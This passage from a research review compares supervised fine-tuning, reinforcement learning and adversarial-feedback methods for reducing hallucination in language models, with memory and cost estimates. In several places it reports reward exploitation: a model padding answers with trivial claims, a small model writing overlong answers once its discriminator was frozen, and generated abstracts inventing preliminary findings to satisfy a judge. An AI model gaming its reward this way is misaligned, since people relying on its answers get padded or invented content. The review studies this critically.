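The paper gives unusually good evidence of how this happened. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The average biography therefore lost about 16 false claims and almost no true ones. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model abstained 55.2% of the time, and the share of its attempts that were right rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers told it to guess even if unsure, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. Training had left its knowledge unchanged but taught it to leave out what it was likely to get wrong.

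Graders from another developer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, scored the claims and the short answers, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned to produce answers the checker accepts. However, the reward doesn't penalize a false claim if no retrieved page contradicts it, so an invented birthday for an obscure person could still receive a reward of 1.

The fairest comparison of RL with SFT in this paper is the one that uses VeriScore, because both arms used the same score. SFT lowered the 8B model's rate on long answers by 1 point and RL lowered it by 21. This is some of the best evidence that RL can make better use of a factual check than SFT can. But the SFT arm was a weak version of what SFT can do with the same checker. The RL arm received new verdicts throughout training, while SFT had one batch of eight answers per prompt, and the best of those still contained false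 claims. Researchers could have deleted these claims, as Becker and colleagues did with expert answers, or repeated the sampling after each round of SFT. They could also have trained the model to answer "I don't know" when all eight answers failed.

Binary RL also appeared to preserve general ability better than RL with VeriScore. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, the 8B model went from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore. Chen and colleagues argue that a graded score encourages the model to pad its answers with safe, trivial statements. They say they stopped training when any benchmark of general ability fell by more than 10%, but the VeriScore model fell by 23% on AlpacaEval, so they may not have applied the rule equally strictly to both runs. The binary reward had a similar problem when the drift penalty was too weak,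 and the model wrote very short answers.

### How much truth is lost along with the falsehoods?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar all-or-nothing reward for long answers, with small deductions for bad formatting and for giving little information. On short questions, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing had a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model had more than a 10% chance of being right. They trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, both of which had already been through RL.

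Even this small reward for refusing greatly reduced wrong answers. On SimpleQA, MiMo's fell from 51.1% to 14.2% and Qwen's from 70.6% to 13.0%. Neither model ever got more than 3% of these questions right, so nearly all of the improvement came from abstention. On TriviaQA, an easier set, correct answers also rose by 9 points for MiMo and 12 for Qwen. Better recall or formatting on familiar kinds of question is a more likely explanation than new knowledge, since the training data included TriviaQA questions, the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, and accuracy on SimpleQA didn't improve.

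For long answers, multiplying the published number of claims by their accuracy gives the number of true claims in an average answer, and the remaining claims are false. Each test had 100 prompts.

| Model and test | True claims, before | True claims, after | False claims, before | False claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, biographies | 3.8 | 3.1 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen, biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
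| MiMo, LongFact | 19.7 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen, LongFact | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

On biographies, where the models were mostly wrong initially, RL removed many falsehoods with little or no downside. On LongFact, where the models were already about 85% to 90% accurate, each lost between 5 and 6 true claims while removing about 2 false ones. Many users would not want that trade. The all-or-nothing reward encourages it because a single error in 20 claims loses the model the entire reward.

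Wang and colleagues rewarded the number of claims to encourage longer answers. This worked, but the answers were the least accurate of all the versions tested. When they gave partial credit for the share of supported claims, claim accuracy was slightly better than with the binary, all-or-nothing reward. The large advantage that Chen and colleagues found for a binary reward may therefore depend on how they built their graded reward.

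On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, MiMo's share of fully supported answers rose from 35.0% to 79.4%. This improvement is less certain than it looks because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both provided the reward and graded the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the biographies and LongFact, so those results are more independent.

In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions. It had learned to follow the instruction, so a hallucination rate measured with the instruction may not apply to users who leave it out. The paper has no SFT arm and uses MiMo and Qwen as their own baselines.

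### Using the model's own signals as the reward

In arguing for RL, Schulman assumes that a model has some internal sign of whether it knows an answer. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, looked for that sign in Gemma 3 12B using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and built a reward from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers, and the probes were trained to predict those labels. Given one false and one true claim, the main probe rated the false one more likely to be false 94% of the time, which is good support for Schulman's assumption.

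Training then worked as follows:

1. Gemma writes a long answer, and the probes find claims that are probably false.
2. In a separate prompt, the model decides whether to keep, withdraw or correct each of these claims, and writes the new text.
3. Other probes score the withdrawal or correction, and RL uses the score as the reward.

Throughout training, the probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for training to mask the model's uncertainty from them. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on probe rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimated that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

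The paper's headline figure is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of this requires the probes to keep running while the model is in use. Inserting corrections into the answer made the text that followed more accurate, which accounts for 35 of the 58 points. The corrections themselves account for another 13, and only 10 come from the trained model writing better answers on its own. Inserting corrections from Gemma before the RL fine-tuning already reduced false claims by about a quarter, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on RL.

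The 10% reduction matters more for comparing training methods. False claims per answer fell from 17.5 to 15.8, while the total number of claims stayed at about 63. This is the only result here in which hallucination fell without the model saying less or declining to answer more often. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so they don't seem to have become noticeably worse in other ways. The model may have learned to choose claims it was more confident in, but the experiment can't confirm this.

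The effect is small, and some of it may reflect Gemini's mistakes, because Gemini both labeled the data for the probes and graded the final answers. The main results compare the RL model only with the original Gemma. SFT on the best corrections, chosen with the same probes, might have produced a similar improvement.

### What developers report about their own models

Shi et al. and Wang et al. both cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. But system cards report on finished models, which can differ in many ways besides their RL training.

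OpenAI's results for two small reasoning models don't show how much RL contributed to the drop in wrong answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate of wrong answers was 49 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, mostly because it abstained more often. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, SFT with "I don't know" labels lowered Qwen's rate by 50 points, and RL with a three-valued reward lowered it by 48, so either method could produce a change of the size OpenAI reported. OpenAI's 2026 figure for GPT-6 Astra, from an internal benchmark, has the same limitation. Isolating RL's contribution would require the same figures for the model just before its RL stage and for a copy given more SFT.

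## Has adversarial feedback been tested against hallucination?

The factuality rewards in these experiments all require someone or something to check facts. Adversarial-feedback tuning needs only a collection of expert answers, because its reward comes from a second model that learns to distinguish those answers from the trained model's. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed a version called reinforcement learning with generative adversarial feedback (RLGAF) in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*. They expected RLGAF to cause less hallucination than SFT but did not measure hallucination, and nobody appears to have published that test since.

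### How the two models train against each other

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which researchers have used mostly to produce images. A generator makes samples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In RLGAF the generator is the language model that the developer wants to fine-tune. The discriminator is another language model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the probability $D$ that the answer came from an expert. Training repeats three steps:

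1. The generator answers a batch of prompts.
2. The discriminator trains on expert answers, labeled 1, and on the generator's answers, labeled 0.
3. The generator writes new answers, the discriminator scores them, and PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The discriminator's loss is the average of its losses on the two kinds of answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_D(\psi) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^\star)}\big[\log D_\psi(x,y^\star)\big] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\big(1-D_\psi(x,y)\big)\big]$$

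Here $\psi$ stands for the discriminator's weights, $y^\star$ for an expert's answer and $y$ for the generator's. If the discriminator gives every answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. If it gives expert answers 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.16.

An image generator can learn from its discriminator without RL. Pixel values are continuous, so calculus can be used to work out how a small change to each pixel would alter the score, and then how to change the generator's weights. Text consists of separate tokens, and no small change turns "June" into "July", so the calculation can't get past the step where the generator picks a token. RL avoids this problem because it needs only a score for the finished answer.

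Zhang and colleagues also tried to avoid RL with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces each choice of token with a smooth approximation, but the generator kept repeating one word or ended its answer immediately. In the main experiment they used PPO with the InstructGPT objective, replacing the reward model's score with the discriminator's.

Unlike RLHF, RLGAF needs no human rankings, and its discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest answers, so a trick that fools it may not work for long. But the two models have to stay evenly matched, because if the discriminator recognizes every generated answer, all the scores are close to zero and the generator learns little. In one trial with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the generator's answers had deteriorated into strings of words such as "Copyright" and "Advertisements" by the 50th iteration.

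### Does it help if the model never sees the expert's answers?

Much like Schulman, Zhang and colleagues expected SFT to cause hallucination because it trains a model to copy an expert's certainty or doubt regardless of the model's own knowledge. In RLGAF the generator receives only the prompts and the scores for its own answers, so they hypothesized that it would hallucinate less.

Part of this is plausible, because RLGAF can reinforce only answers that the generator produces. It would therefore teach few new facts and should cause little of the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found.

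The scores still carry information about the expert answers, though, and it matters what they reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a standard result about the best possible discriminator:

$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x) + \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

An answer scores well if experts give it more often than the generator does. Suppose experts always give the right birthday, while the generator gives the right date 10% of the time, a wrong date 50% of the time and "I don't know" 40% of the time. A discriminator that hasn't learned the date has to score all dates alike.

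| Answer | Experts | Generator | Score from a discriminator that knows the date | Score from one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right date | 100% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| A wrong date | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.63 |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

Without the facts, the discriminator can't penalize a fluent false statement, so it gives the wrong date the same score as the right one. It also penalizes the honest answer because experts never wrote it. Even with the facts, it acts as a binary grader, so it still rewards guessing. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem, but here it enters through the reward.

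Adding abstentions to the expert answers has limited benefit. If experts wrote "I don't know" for 40% of people, and the discriminator couldn't predict which ones, a date and an abstention would both score 0.5. The reward would keep the generator's overall abstention rate at 40%, but it wouldn't favor abstaining on the people the generator had no information about.

### Can a discriminator learn to recognize errors?

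Damani and colleagues tested adversarial feedback on the task of correcting faulty computer programs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 examples, each pairing a faulty program with a person's correction. In one version of the training, the only reward came from a discriminator that compared the model's corrections with the human ones. This model learned to make small edits, as people do, but did not fix more programs. When the researchers also required each program to pass its tests, the share of working corrections rose from 50% to 65%. They concluded that the style of an edit is easier to learn from examples than its correctness. If the discriminator had learned to recognize correct programs, its score would have rewarded correctness.

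The discriminator in that experiment started as a copy of the generator. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) got much better results with larger discriminators, which they call judges. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, and the only reward was the judge's estimate of whether an answer came from the reference set. The generator reasoned before answering, but the judge saw only the prompt and the final answer. The table shows accuracy on new problems, with the judge's size in parentheses.

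| Training | Four-digit multiplication | Arithmetic puzzles in code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the reference answers | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| RL with a correctness reward | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| RL with a smaller judge | 86.1% (0.6B) | 71.8% (1.7B) | 77.3% (8B) |
| RL with a larger judge | 94.9% (4B) | 87.8% (32B) | 81.6% (32B) |

With a large enough judge, adversarial feedback matched or beat the correctness reward on all three tasks. Bou and colleagues ran it longer than the correctness baselines, so its narrow wins don't show that it is the better method. The comparison with SFT is harder to interpret because the reference answers contained no reasoning. SFT probably taught the model to write a product without working it out, which would explain the 0.5%. SFT did best on chemical formulas, where skipping the reasoning seems to matter less.

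The results refute the idea that a discriminator can only learn style, but they don't carry over easily to birthdays. Multiplication follows rules that a discriminator can learn from examples. For instance, the last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product. A person's name doesn't determine their birthday, so a discriminator can recognize a wrong date only if the right one was in its pretraining data or in the reference answers. A discriminator much larger than the generator would have memorized more birthdays and could penalize some of the dates the generator invents. None of the paper's five tasks tests this.

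One of those tasks shows how adversarial feedback could encourage hallucination. Bou and colleagues gave a 32B model the titles of grants from the U.S. National Institutes of Health and trained it to write the abstracts, using a 235B judge that compared them with the real ones. Biomedical experts then tried to pick out the generated abstract from each pair. They were wrong 55% of the time, compared with 44% before the model's training.

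As training went on, the abstracts began to include hypotheses based on "purported preliminary findings". The model had only a title, so it must have invented those findings. Real abstracts often report preliminary results, so a judge that scores text on its resemblance to real abstracts will reward text that appears to report them. The researchers' prompt asked for a plausible abstract, so this is partly what they requested. They suggest giving both the generator and the judge real results in future work, which would let the judge check the abstract against those results.

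### The three-way experiment of 2023

Zhang and colleagues compared SFT, RLHF and RLGAF on two versions of Pythia 1.4B, a small open model. One was the plain pretrained model. The other had "gpt4all" in its name, which suggests it had already been trained on GPT4All, a collection of chatbot answers. If so, only the plain model was a proper test of the hypothesis, because the other had been trained on many example answers before RLGAF began.

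The prompts and expert answers came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. SFT made 3 or 10 passes over 9,314 examples. RLHF used 864 or 1,632 samples and a ready-made reward model. RLGAF used 150 or 570 expert answers and gave them only to the discriminator.

Three people rated the answers to 30 prompts as good (1), average (0) or bad (−1). The improvement score for a prompt is the trained model's rating minus the base model's, and the table shows the total over all 30 prompts. GPT-4 later rated the models on the same prompts with the same rubric.

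| Training | Plain Pythia, people | Plain Pythia, GPT-4 | GPT4All version, people | GPT4All version, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 3 passes | −21 | −4 | −2 | 7 |
| SFT, 10 passes | −14 | −5 | −9 | 5 |
| RLHF, 864 samples | −2 | −22 | 1 | 5 |
| RLHF, 1,632 samples | −5 | −19 | −3 | 1 |
| RLGAF, 150 expert answers | 4 | −15 | −1 | −3 |
| RLGAF, 570 expert answers | 2 | 14 | 5 | 1 |

The human raters gave RLGAF the three highest scores, but GPT-4 often disagreed with them. They rated RLGAF with 150 expert answers 4 points above plain Pythia, while GPT-4 rated it 15 points below. With only 30 prompts, the gaps between RLGAF and RLHF in the human ratings could easily be due to chance.

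SFT also had a different baseline. Zhang and colleagues used QLoRA for SFT and LoRA for the two RL methods, and rated the base model separately in each setup because the choice affects its answers. A low SFT score could therefore partly reflect a base model that did well under QLoRA.

GPT-4 also rated answers to 200 new prompts, including runs in which all three methods had 150 or 570 samples.

| Training | Plain Pythia, 150 | Plain Pythia, 570 | GPT4All version, 150 | GPT4All version, 570 |
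|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 3 passes | −31 | 0 | −9 | −17 |
| SFT, 10 passes | −18 | −5 | −8 | −21 |
| RLHF | −2 | −48 | 2 | −15 |
| RLGAF | −9 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

RLGAF did best in three of the four columns. Its highest score, 11 points over 200 prompts, is an average improvement of about a twentieth of a rating level, so it leads mainly because the other methods made the models worse. One possible reason is that RLGAF changed the models very little. Another is that the RLHF baseline was weak, since its reward hardly rose during training and the researchers had the resources to try only a few learning rates.

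The sample sizes in this table are also not directly comparable, because those for RLGAF count only expert answers. Each training round used 10 expert answers for the discriminator and 100 samples for the generator. If that ratio held throughout, the generator trained on about 1,500 samples in the smaller run and 5,700 in the larger one, ten times as many as RLHF had in the matched runs. Zhang and colleagues describe RLGAF as more sample-efficient, which may be true of expert answers but not of training as a whole.

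### A false answer could count as good

None of these scores measures hallucination. Under the rubric, an answer was good if it was coherent conversation with at most one repetition, "even if the answer is factually incorrect". An answer that was possibly correct but incoherent and repetitive was average. A model would therefore have improved its score by replacing correct answers that were incoherent and repetitive with coherent false ones.

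The examples given to GPT-4 with the rubric show this. The good example responds to a question about how attention works in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It never mentions attention and wrongly claims that each layer's output changes the values in the layer before it. The average example repeats itself but correctly describes binary search as an algorithm for finding an item in a list, so a factuality test would have ranked it above the good one.

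A similar case appears in an earlier trial in the paper, in which Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with adversarial feedback on short question-answering examples, using an RL algorithm simpler than PPO. They asked for the net worth of the richest man on earth. Before this training, GPT-2 replied that the richest man on earth was the richest man on earth. Afterward, it answered $1.5 trillion, several times the largest fortune at the time. The model had learned to give a specific answer to such a question, but not the correct one. This is a single example from a very weak model, but a discriminator without the facts would reward this kind of error.

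In the Pythia experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the supporting text from every question to save memory, and wrote that they would therefore not evaluate hallucination. Without that text, they could not test whether answers stayed faithful to a source, but they could still have asked short factual questions that need no source. In their discussion of limitations, they wrote that hardware had kept them from comparing hallucination under the three methods, and invited "researchers with access to better resources" to test the hypothesis.

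### Later work on imitating a stronger model

Later studies of adversarial methods have come close to the missing experiment but have not run it. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator to train small models to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, a method they call generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator trains on pairs of answers, with the same loss as an RLHF reward model, to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the small model's. GRPO then trains the small model to raise the score the discriminator gives its answers.

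The study used 200,000 prompts and five small models, and it included SFT on the same GPT-5-Chat answers. GAD normally starts with one pass of SFT on those answers, so the model does see them. The researchers also tried GAD without this pass on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings, with GPT-5-Chat scoring 51.7 on the chat prompts.

| Training | Chat prompts | Three other test sets |
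|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| SFT on GPT-5-Chat's answers | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD without the SFT pass | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |

The third row is the closest to a modern RLGAF run, because the small model trained only on its own answers, not GPT-5-Chat's. It scored slightly higher than SFT, but showing the model GPT-5-Chat's answers first improved it further. Any harm from seeing those answers was too small to cancel the benefit in these ratings.

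However, the ratings can't show whether hallucination rose or fell. GPT-4o gave a single score for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, so extra detail could make up for a false claim. On the chat prompts, GAD's answers were 29% longer than SFT's (414 tokens against 320), so they could contain more false claims even at the same rate. Hallucination hasn't been measured here, but this would be a good setting for that test because the model is imitating a much stronger one, which is the case that worried Schulman.

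Chi and colleagues also found that the discriminator has to keep training. When it was frozen, the small model began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. This did not happen over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training. Unlike Bou and colleagues, they got slightly worse results from a discriminator larger than the generator. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a larger discriminator can help more when answers are right or wrong than when it mostly compares styles.

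Other recent work tries to make adversarial training more effective. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model and a critic on expert answers to reasoning questions, both of which reason before responding. According to Bou and colleagues, this method is less accurate than RL with correctness rewards. Two papers from September 2026 build on GAD. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines which of the small model's answers the discriminator should train on, and *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) examines how to turn the critic's scores into advantages for GRPO.

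### What changes when the critic can check facts?

Of the adversarial methods, *RLAC* (2025) has the clearest factuality results, and it uses no expert answers. A generator writes a biography, and a critic flags one claim as likely false. An outside checker based on FActScore then checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Both models train on their own latest output in repeated rounds of DPO.

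The researchers trained Qwen3 models on biographies of 120 people and tested them on 50 others. They compared the method with FactTune, which checks every claim, and with ArmoRM, a general reward model that doesn't check claims. The table shows the average number of true and false claims in eight-sentence biographies.

| Training | 4B, true | 4B, false | 8B, true | 8B, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
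| None beyond the released model | 19.6 | 12.1 | 22.5 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM, no claims checked | 21.0 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 8.9 |
| FactTune, every claim checked | 20.7 | 6.0 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Adversarial critic, selected claims checked | 21.6 | 4.8 | 24.3 | 3.0 |

With the adversarial critic, the 8B model's hallucination rate fell from about 35% to 11% of claims. The model made fewer claims in total but slightly more true ones, so the rate did not fall only because it left things out. The critic's main advantage over FactTune was that it needed fewer checks to train the 8B model, about 77,000 instead of 439,000. The two methods ended with similar hallucination rates.

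Two variations with the 4B model help separate the effect of the fact checks from that of adversarial training. In one, the researchers replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, and the average biography had 19.8 true claims and 12.8 false ones, slightly worse than before training. The critic therefore didn't help without reliable verdicts. A discriminator trained on expert answers would at least give consistent scores, so random verdicts are a harsher test, but the result fits the calculation for birthdays.

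When the researchers froze the critic and kept the real checker, the model made 17.8 true claims and 3.8 false ones, a hallucination rate of about 17.5%. This was slightly lower than the 18.3% with a critic that kept training. The factual checks therefore account for the fall in the rate, while continuing to train the critic helped the model keep more of its true claims.

The size of the improvement is less certain because FActScore both supplied the training verdicts and graded the test. *RLAC* has no SFT arm, and its critic never compares the generator's answers with an expert's. The paper is good evidence that a critic can reduce the resources needed for factual rewards, but it doesn't test whether hiding expert answers from a model reduces hallucination.

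## How do hardware limits leave the question unanswered?

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiment on one A100, a data-center GPU they could use for limited hours through Google Colab Pro. Adversarial feedback is hard to fit on a single GPU because it trains at least two models at once, and other kinds of RL have a milder version of this problem. The RL arm usually needs more memory and time than the SFT arm, so researchers on a small budget tend to cut it back the most. They then can't tell whether a poor result came from RL or from the cuts.

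### How much memory does each method need?

A model that only answers prompts takes up about 2 bytes of GPU memory per parameter (a parameter is one of its weights). Training it with Adam, the usual optimizer, takes about 16:

$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{weight}}+\underbrace{2}_{\text{gradient}}+\underbrace{4}_{\text{precise copy of the weight}}+\underbrace{4+4}_{\text{Adam's running averages}}=16$$

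The gradient gives the direction to move the weight during training. Adam sets the size of each step from two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares. Training software often keeps these averages at higher precision than a model needs to answer prompts, as Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* explains.

The table applies these figures to each method, assuming that all the models in an experiment are the same size.

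| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Bytes per parameter | 1.4 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | the model itself | none | 16 | 22 GB | 112 GB |
| DPO | the model itself | reference | 18 | 25 GB | 126 GB |
| GRPO | the model itself | reward, reference | 20 | 28 GB | 140 GB |
| PPO | the model itself, critic | reward, reference | 36 | 50 GB | 252 GB |
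| Adversarial feedback with GRPO | the model itself, discriminator | reference | 34 | 48 GB | 238 GB |
| Adversarial feedback with PPO | the model itself, critic, discriminator | reference | 50 | 70 GB | 350 GB |

A good gaming GPU has 24 GB of memory, an A100 has 40 or 80 GB, and the newer H200 has 141 GB. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, SFT barely fits on the gaming GPU, while adversarial feedback with PPO nearly fills an 80 GB A100. For a model with 7 billion parameters, SFT needs two 80 GB A100s, PPO needs four, and adversarial feedback needs five.

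These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that training stores in order to compute gradients. They also leave out the cache a model keeps of the text it has already read or written. For a model like Llama 7B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the cache takes up

$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.5 \text{ MB per token}$$

Eight answers to one prompt, at 2,000 tokens each including the prompt, therefore need about 8 GB of cache. If 1,000 of those tokens are a supplied document, removing it halves the cache, unless the software already stores the document's part once for all eight answers. Shorter text also reduces the memory needed for activations. These savings make supplied documents an obvious thing to cut, but without them the experiment can't test whether answers stay faithful to a source.

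In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated that full PPO with Llama 7B would take about 220 GB of memory per GPU, including 101 GB for activations. Although they worked at Microsoft, they did not run it, citing its "extreme cost".

### What LoRA and shared weights save

Most of the 16 bytes are there because training changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing each weight matrix $W$ and training a small addition to it:

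$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, together called an adapter, and $\gamma$ is a constant. A $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Only the adapter's numbers need gradients and Adam's averages. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), a 7B model had 16.7 million trainable parameters, which take less than 0.3 GB at 16 bytes each. The SFT and reward-model stages of that project needed only one 80 GB A100 with LoRA, while full training would have needed four.

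LoRA by itself still leaves four copies of the model in memory during PPO. Santacroce and colleagues reduced that number by sharing copies between roles. With the adapter switched off, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so one copy can serve as both. Their Hydra-PPO uses a single copy for all four roles, with one adapter for the model in training and another for the critic. The table gives their memory figures for Llama 7B, in GB per GPU.

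| Method | Models | Activations | Total | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (estimated) | 112 | 101 | 220 | – |
| PPO with LoRA | 53 | 13 | 68 | 18.8 |
| Hydra-PPO | 16 | 53 | 71 | 6.5 |

The simple arithmetic predicts the LoRA rows well. Llama 7B has 6.7 billion parameters, so four frozen copies should take 54 GB and one copy 13 GB, plus the adapters. The model figure for full PPO is well below 252 GB, probably because the software splits some of the data between GPUs. Hydra-PPO used the memory it saved to process four answers at a time instead of one, so its total did not fall.

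Other projects report different savings. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), LoRA needed 74% to 80% of the peak memory of standard RLHF. *SRPO* (2026) puts LoRA's memory use at 34% of full training in one place and reports a reduction of 72–73% in another. These figures can't both be right if they refer to the same runs. A researcher should measure memory use in a short trial before relying on these percentages.

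The same approach could let adversarial feedback run in much less memory. One 7B model with three adapters of the size above, for the generator, critic and discriminator, would take about 15 GB before activations, instead of 350 GB. However, when Santacroce and colleagues made the trained model and the critic share an adapter as well as the base model, the results were much worse. A discriminator built on the generator's weights also can't be larger than the generator, and Bou and colleagues got their best results with larger discriminators.

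GRPO also saves memory by dropping the critic, which reduces PPO's 36 bytes to 20. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a critic first, then freeze it and use its predictions as the reward in a second stage. During that stage, the model and critic together need 18 bytes instead of 32. But their critic came from an ordinary PPO run with about 560,000 checked answers, so the saving begins only after that run is complete.

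### How long would a proper comparison take, and what would it cost?

Suppose a researcher compares SFT, RLHF and adversarial feedback, with four settings for each method and three seeds for each setting. This requires 36 training runs for one model size, 24 of which use RL.

RL runs are slow mainly because the model has to write answers. In the LoRA experiment by Santacroce and colleagues, each answer took 18.8 seconds, of which generation and scoring took 17.2 and updating the weights took only 1.5. The totals below apply these speeds to a run of 10,000 prompts with eight answers each. The last column assumes one GPU per run at a round price of $2 per GPU-hour.

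| Kind of RL run | Hours per run | Hours for 24 runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with LoRA | 417 | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| Hydra-PPO | 144 | 3,450 | $6,900 |

These are 2023 speeds, and newer software generates text much faster, so the cost today is probably lower. The number and length of answers affect the cost even more. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) trained 7B models with LoRA on shared GPUs with 49 GB of memory. Their default runs used 2,048 prompts and limited answers to 64 tokens. Each run used one GPU, and most took three to six hours. At six hours each, all 24 RL runs would cost less than $300.

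The 36 runs are also more than necessary. The researcher could try each of the four settings with one seed, then train the best setting with three new seeds. This takes seven runs per method, or 21 in total. The final seeds have to be new because the best trial score may be partly due to luck.

Checking claims can cost more than the GPUs. Suppose each answer contains 20 claims and checking each claim with a web-search grader costs one cent. Testing nine finished models on 3,000 long answers each would cost $5,400. Using the same grader as the reward would require checking 1.6 million claims per run, which would cost $16,000, or $384,000 for 24 runs. The one-cent price is an assumption, but Prasad and colleagues also point out that checking costs grow rapidly, because an answer can contain several claims and mainly larger models are good at using search tools. Their probes were about 90 times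 cheaper per rewarded correction, and short questions with reference answers need no search.

### What does each economy take away from the answer?

Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words, which leaves room for only a few claims. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that PPO led their models to write longer summaries. If longer answers also contain more false claims, a test with a tight limit understates how many the RL model would make in use.

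Cutting the number of trial settings hurts RL more than SFT. Mukobi and colleagues spent months and hundreds of runs tuning RLHF to an acceptable level. In one set of sweeps, 37% of the RLHF runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward. If a researcher picked four settings at random from such a sweep, the chance that none of them worked would be

$$0.85^4 \approx 52\%$$

An experienced researcher would do better than this, because a sweep deliberately includes bad settings, but could still be misled. When Mukobi and colleagues varied only the strength of the drift penalty, the four weakest settings, from 0 to 0.1, gave rewards between −2.86 and −2.77. The best setting was 0.2, with a reward of −1.85. Someone who stopped at 0.1 could reasonably have concluded that the penalty made no difference and RLHF did not work.

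PPO's other settings can be just as important. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues first updated the model 2 to 16 times on each batch of answers, and training failed. The model's answers either lost nearly all their variety or became steadily more random. Making one update per batch fixed both problems. A team that had only enough compute for the earlier runs might have blamed the critic, as much of the field had done.

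Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, does not distort a comparison if every arm uses it in the same way. QLoRA keeps the frozen weights in 4 bits, so a 7B model takes up about 3.5 GB instead of 14 GB. Zhang and colleagues used QLoRA only for SFT. They compared the result with a base model in the same format, but this corrects for quantization only if it harms the trained model as much as the untrained one. If it degrades newly learned facts more than old ones, for example, SFT still looks worse than it should.

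RLGAF also used far fewer expert answers than SFT, and its memory needs forced Zhang and colleagues to update the generator after every answer. The method that needs the most compute is often tested least thoroughly. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, the researchers trained three LoRA models for each setting, but represented full PPO by one checkpoint that another team had released. That was sensible on their budget, but it lets readers see how much results vary between runs only for LoRA, not for full PPO.

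Training with one seed instead of three saves two thirds of the compute, but a lucky run can then be mistaken for a better method. Using few test prompts saves almost nothing, because a test with 3,000 short questions needs less than 4% as many answers as an RL run that generates 80,000. A 1.4B model takes up about 3 GB of memory when it isn't training, so Zhang and colleagues could have asked each finished model a few hundred short factual questions on the T4, the 16 GB GPU they used for their earliest trials.

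### Do results with LoRA carry over to full training?

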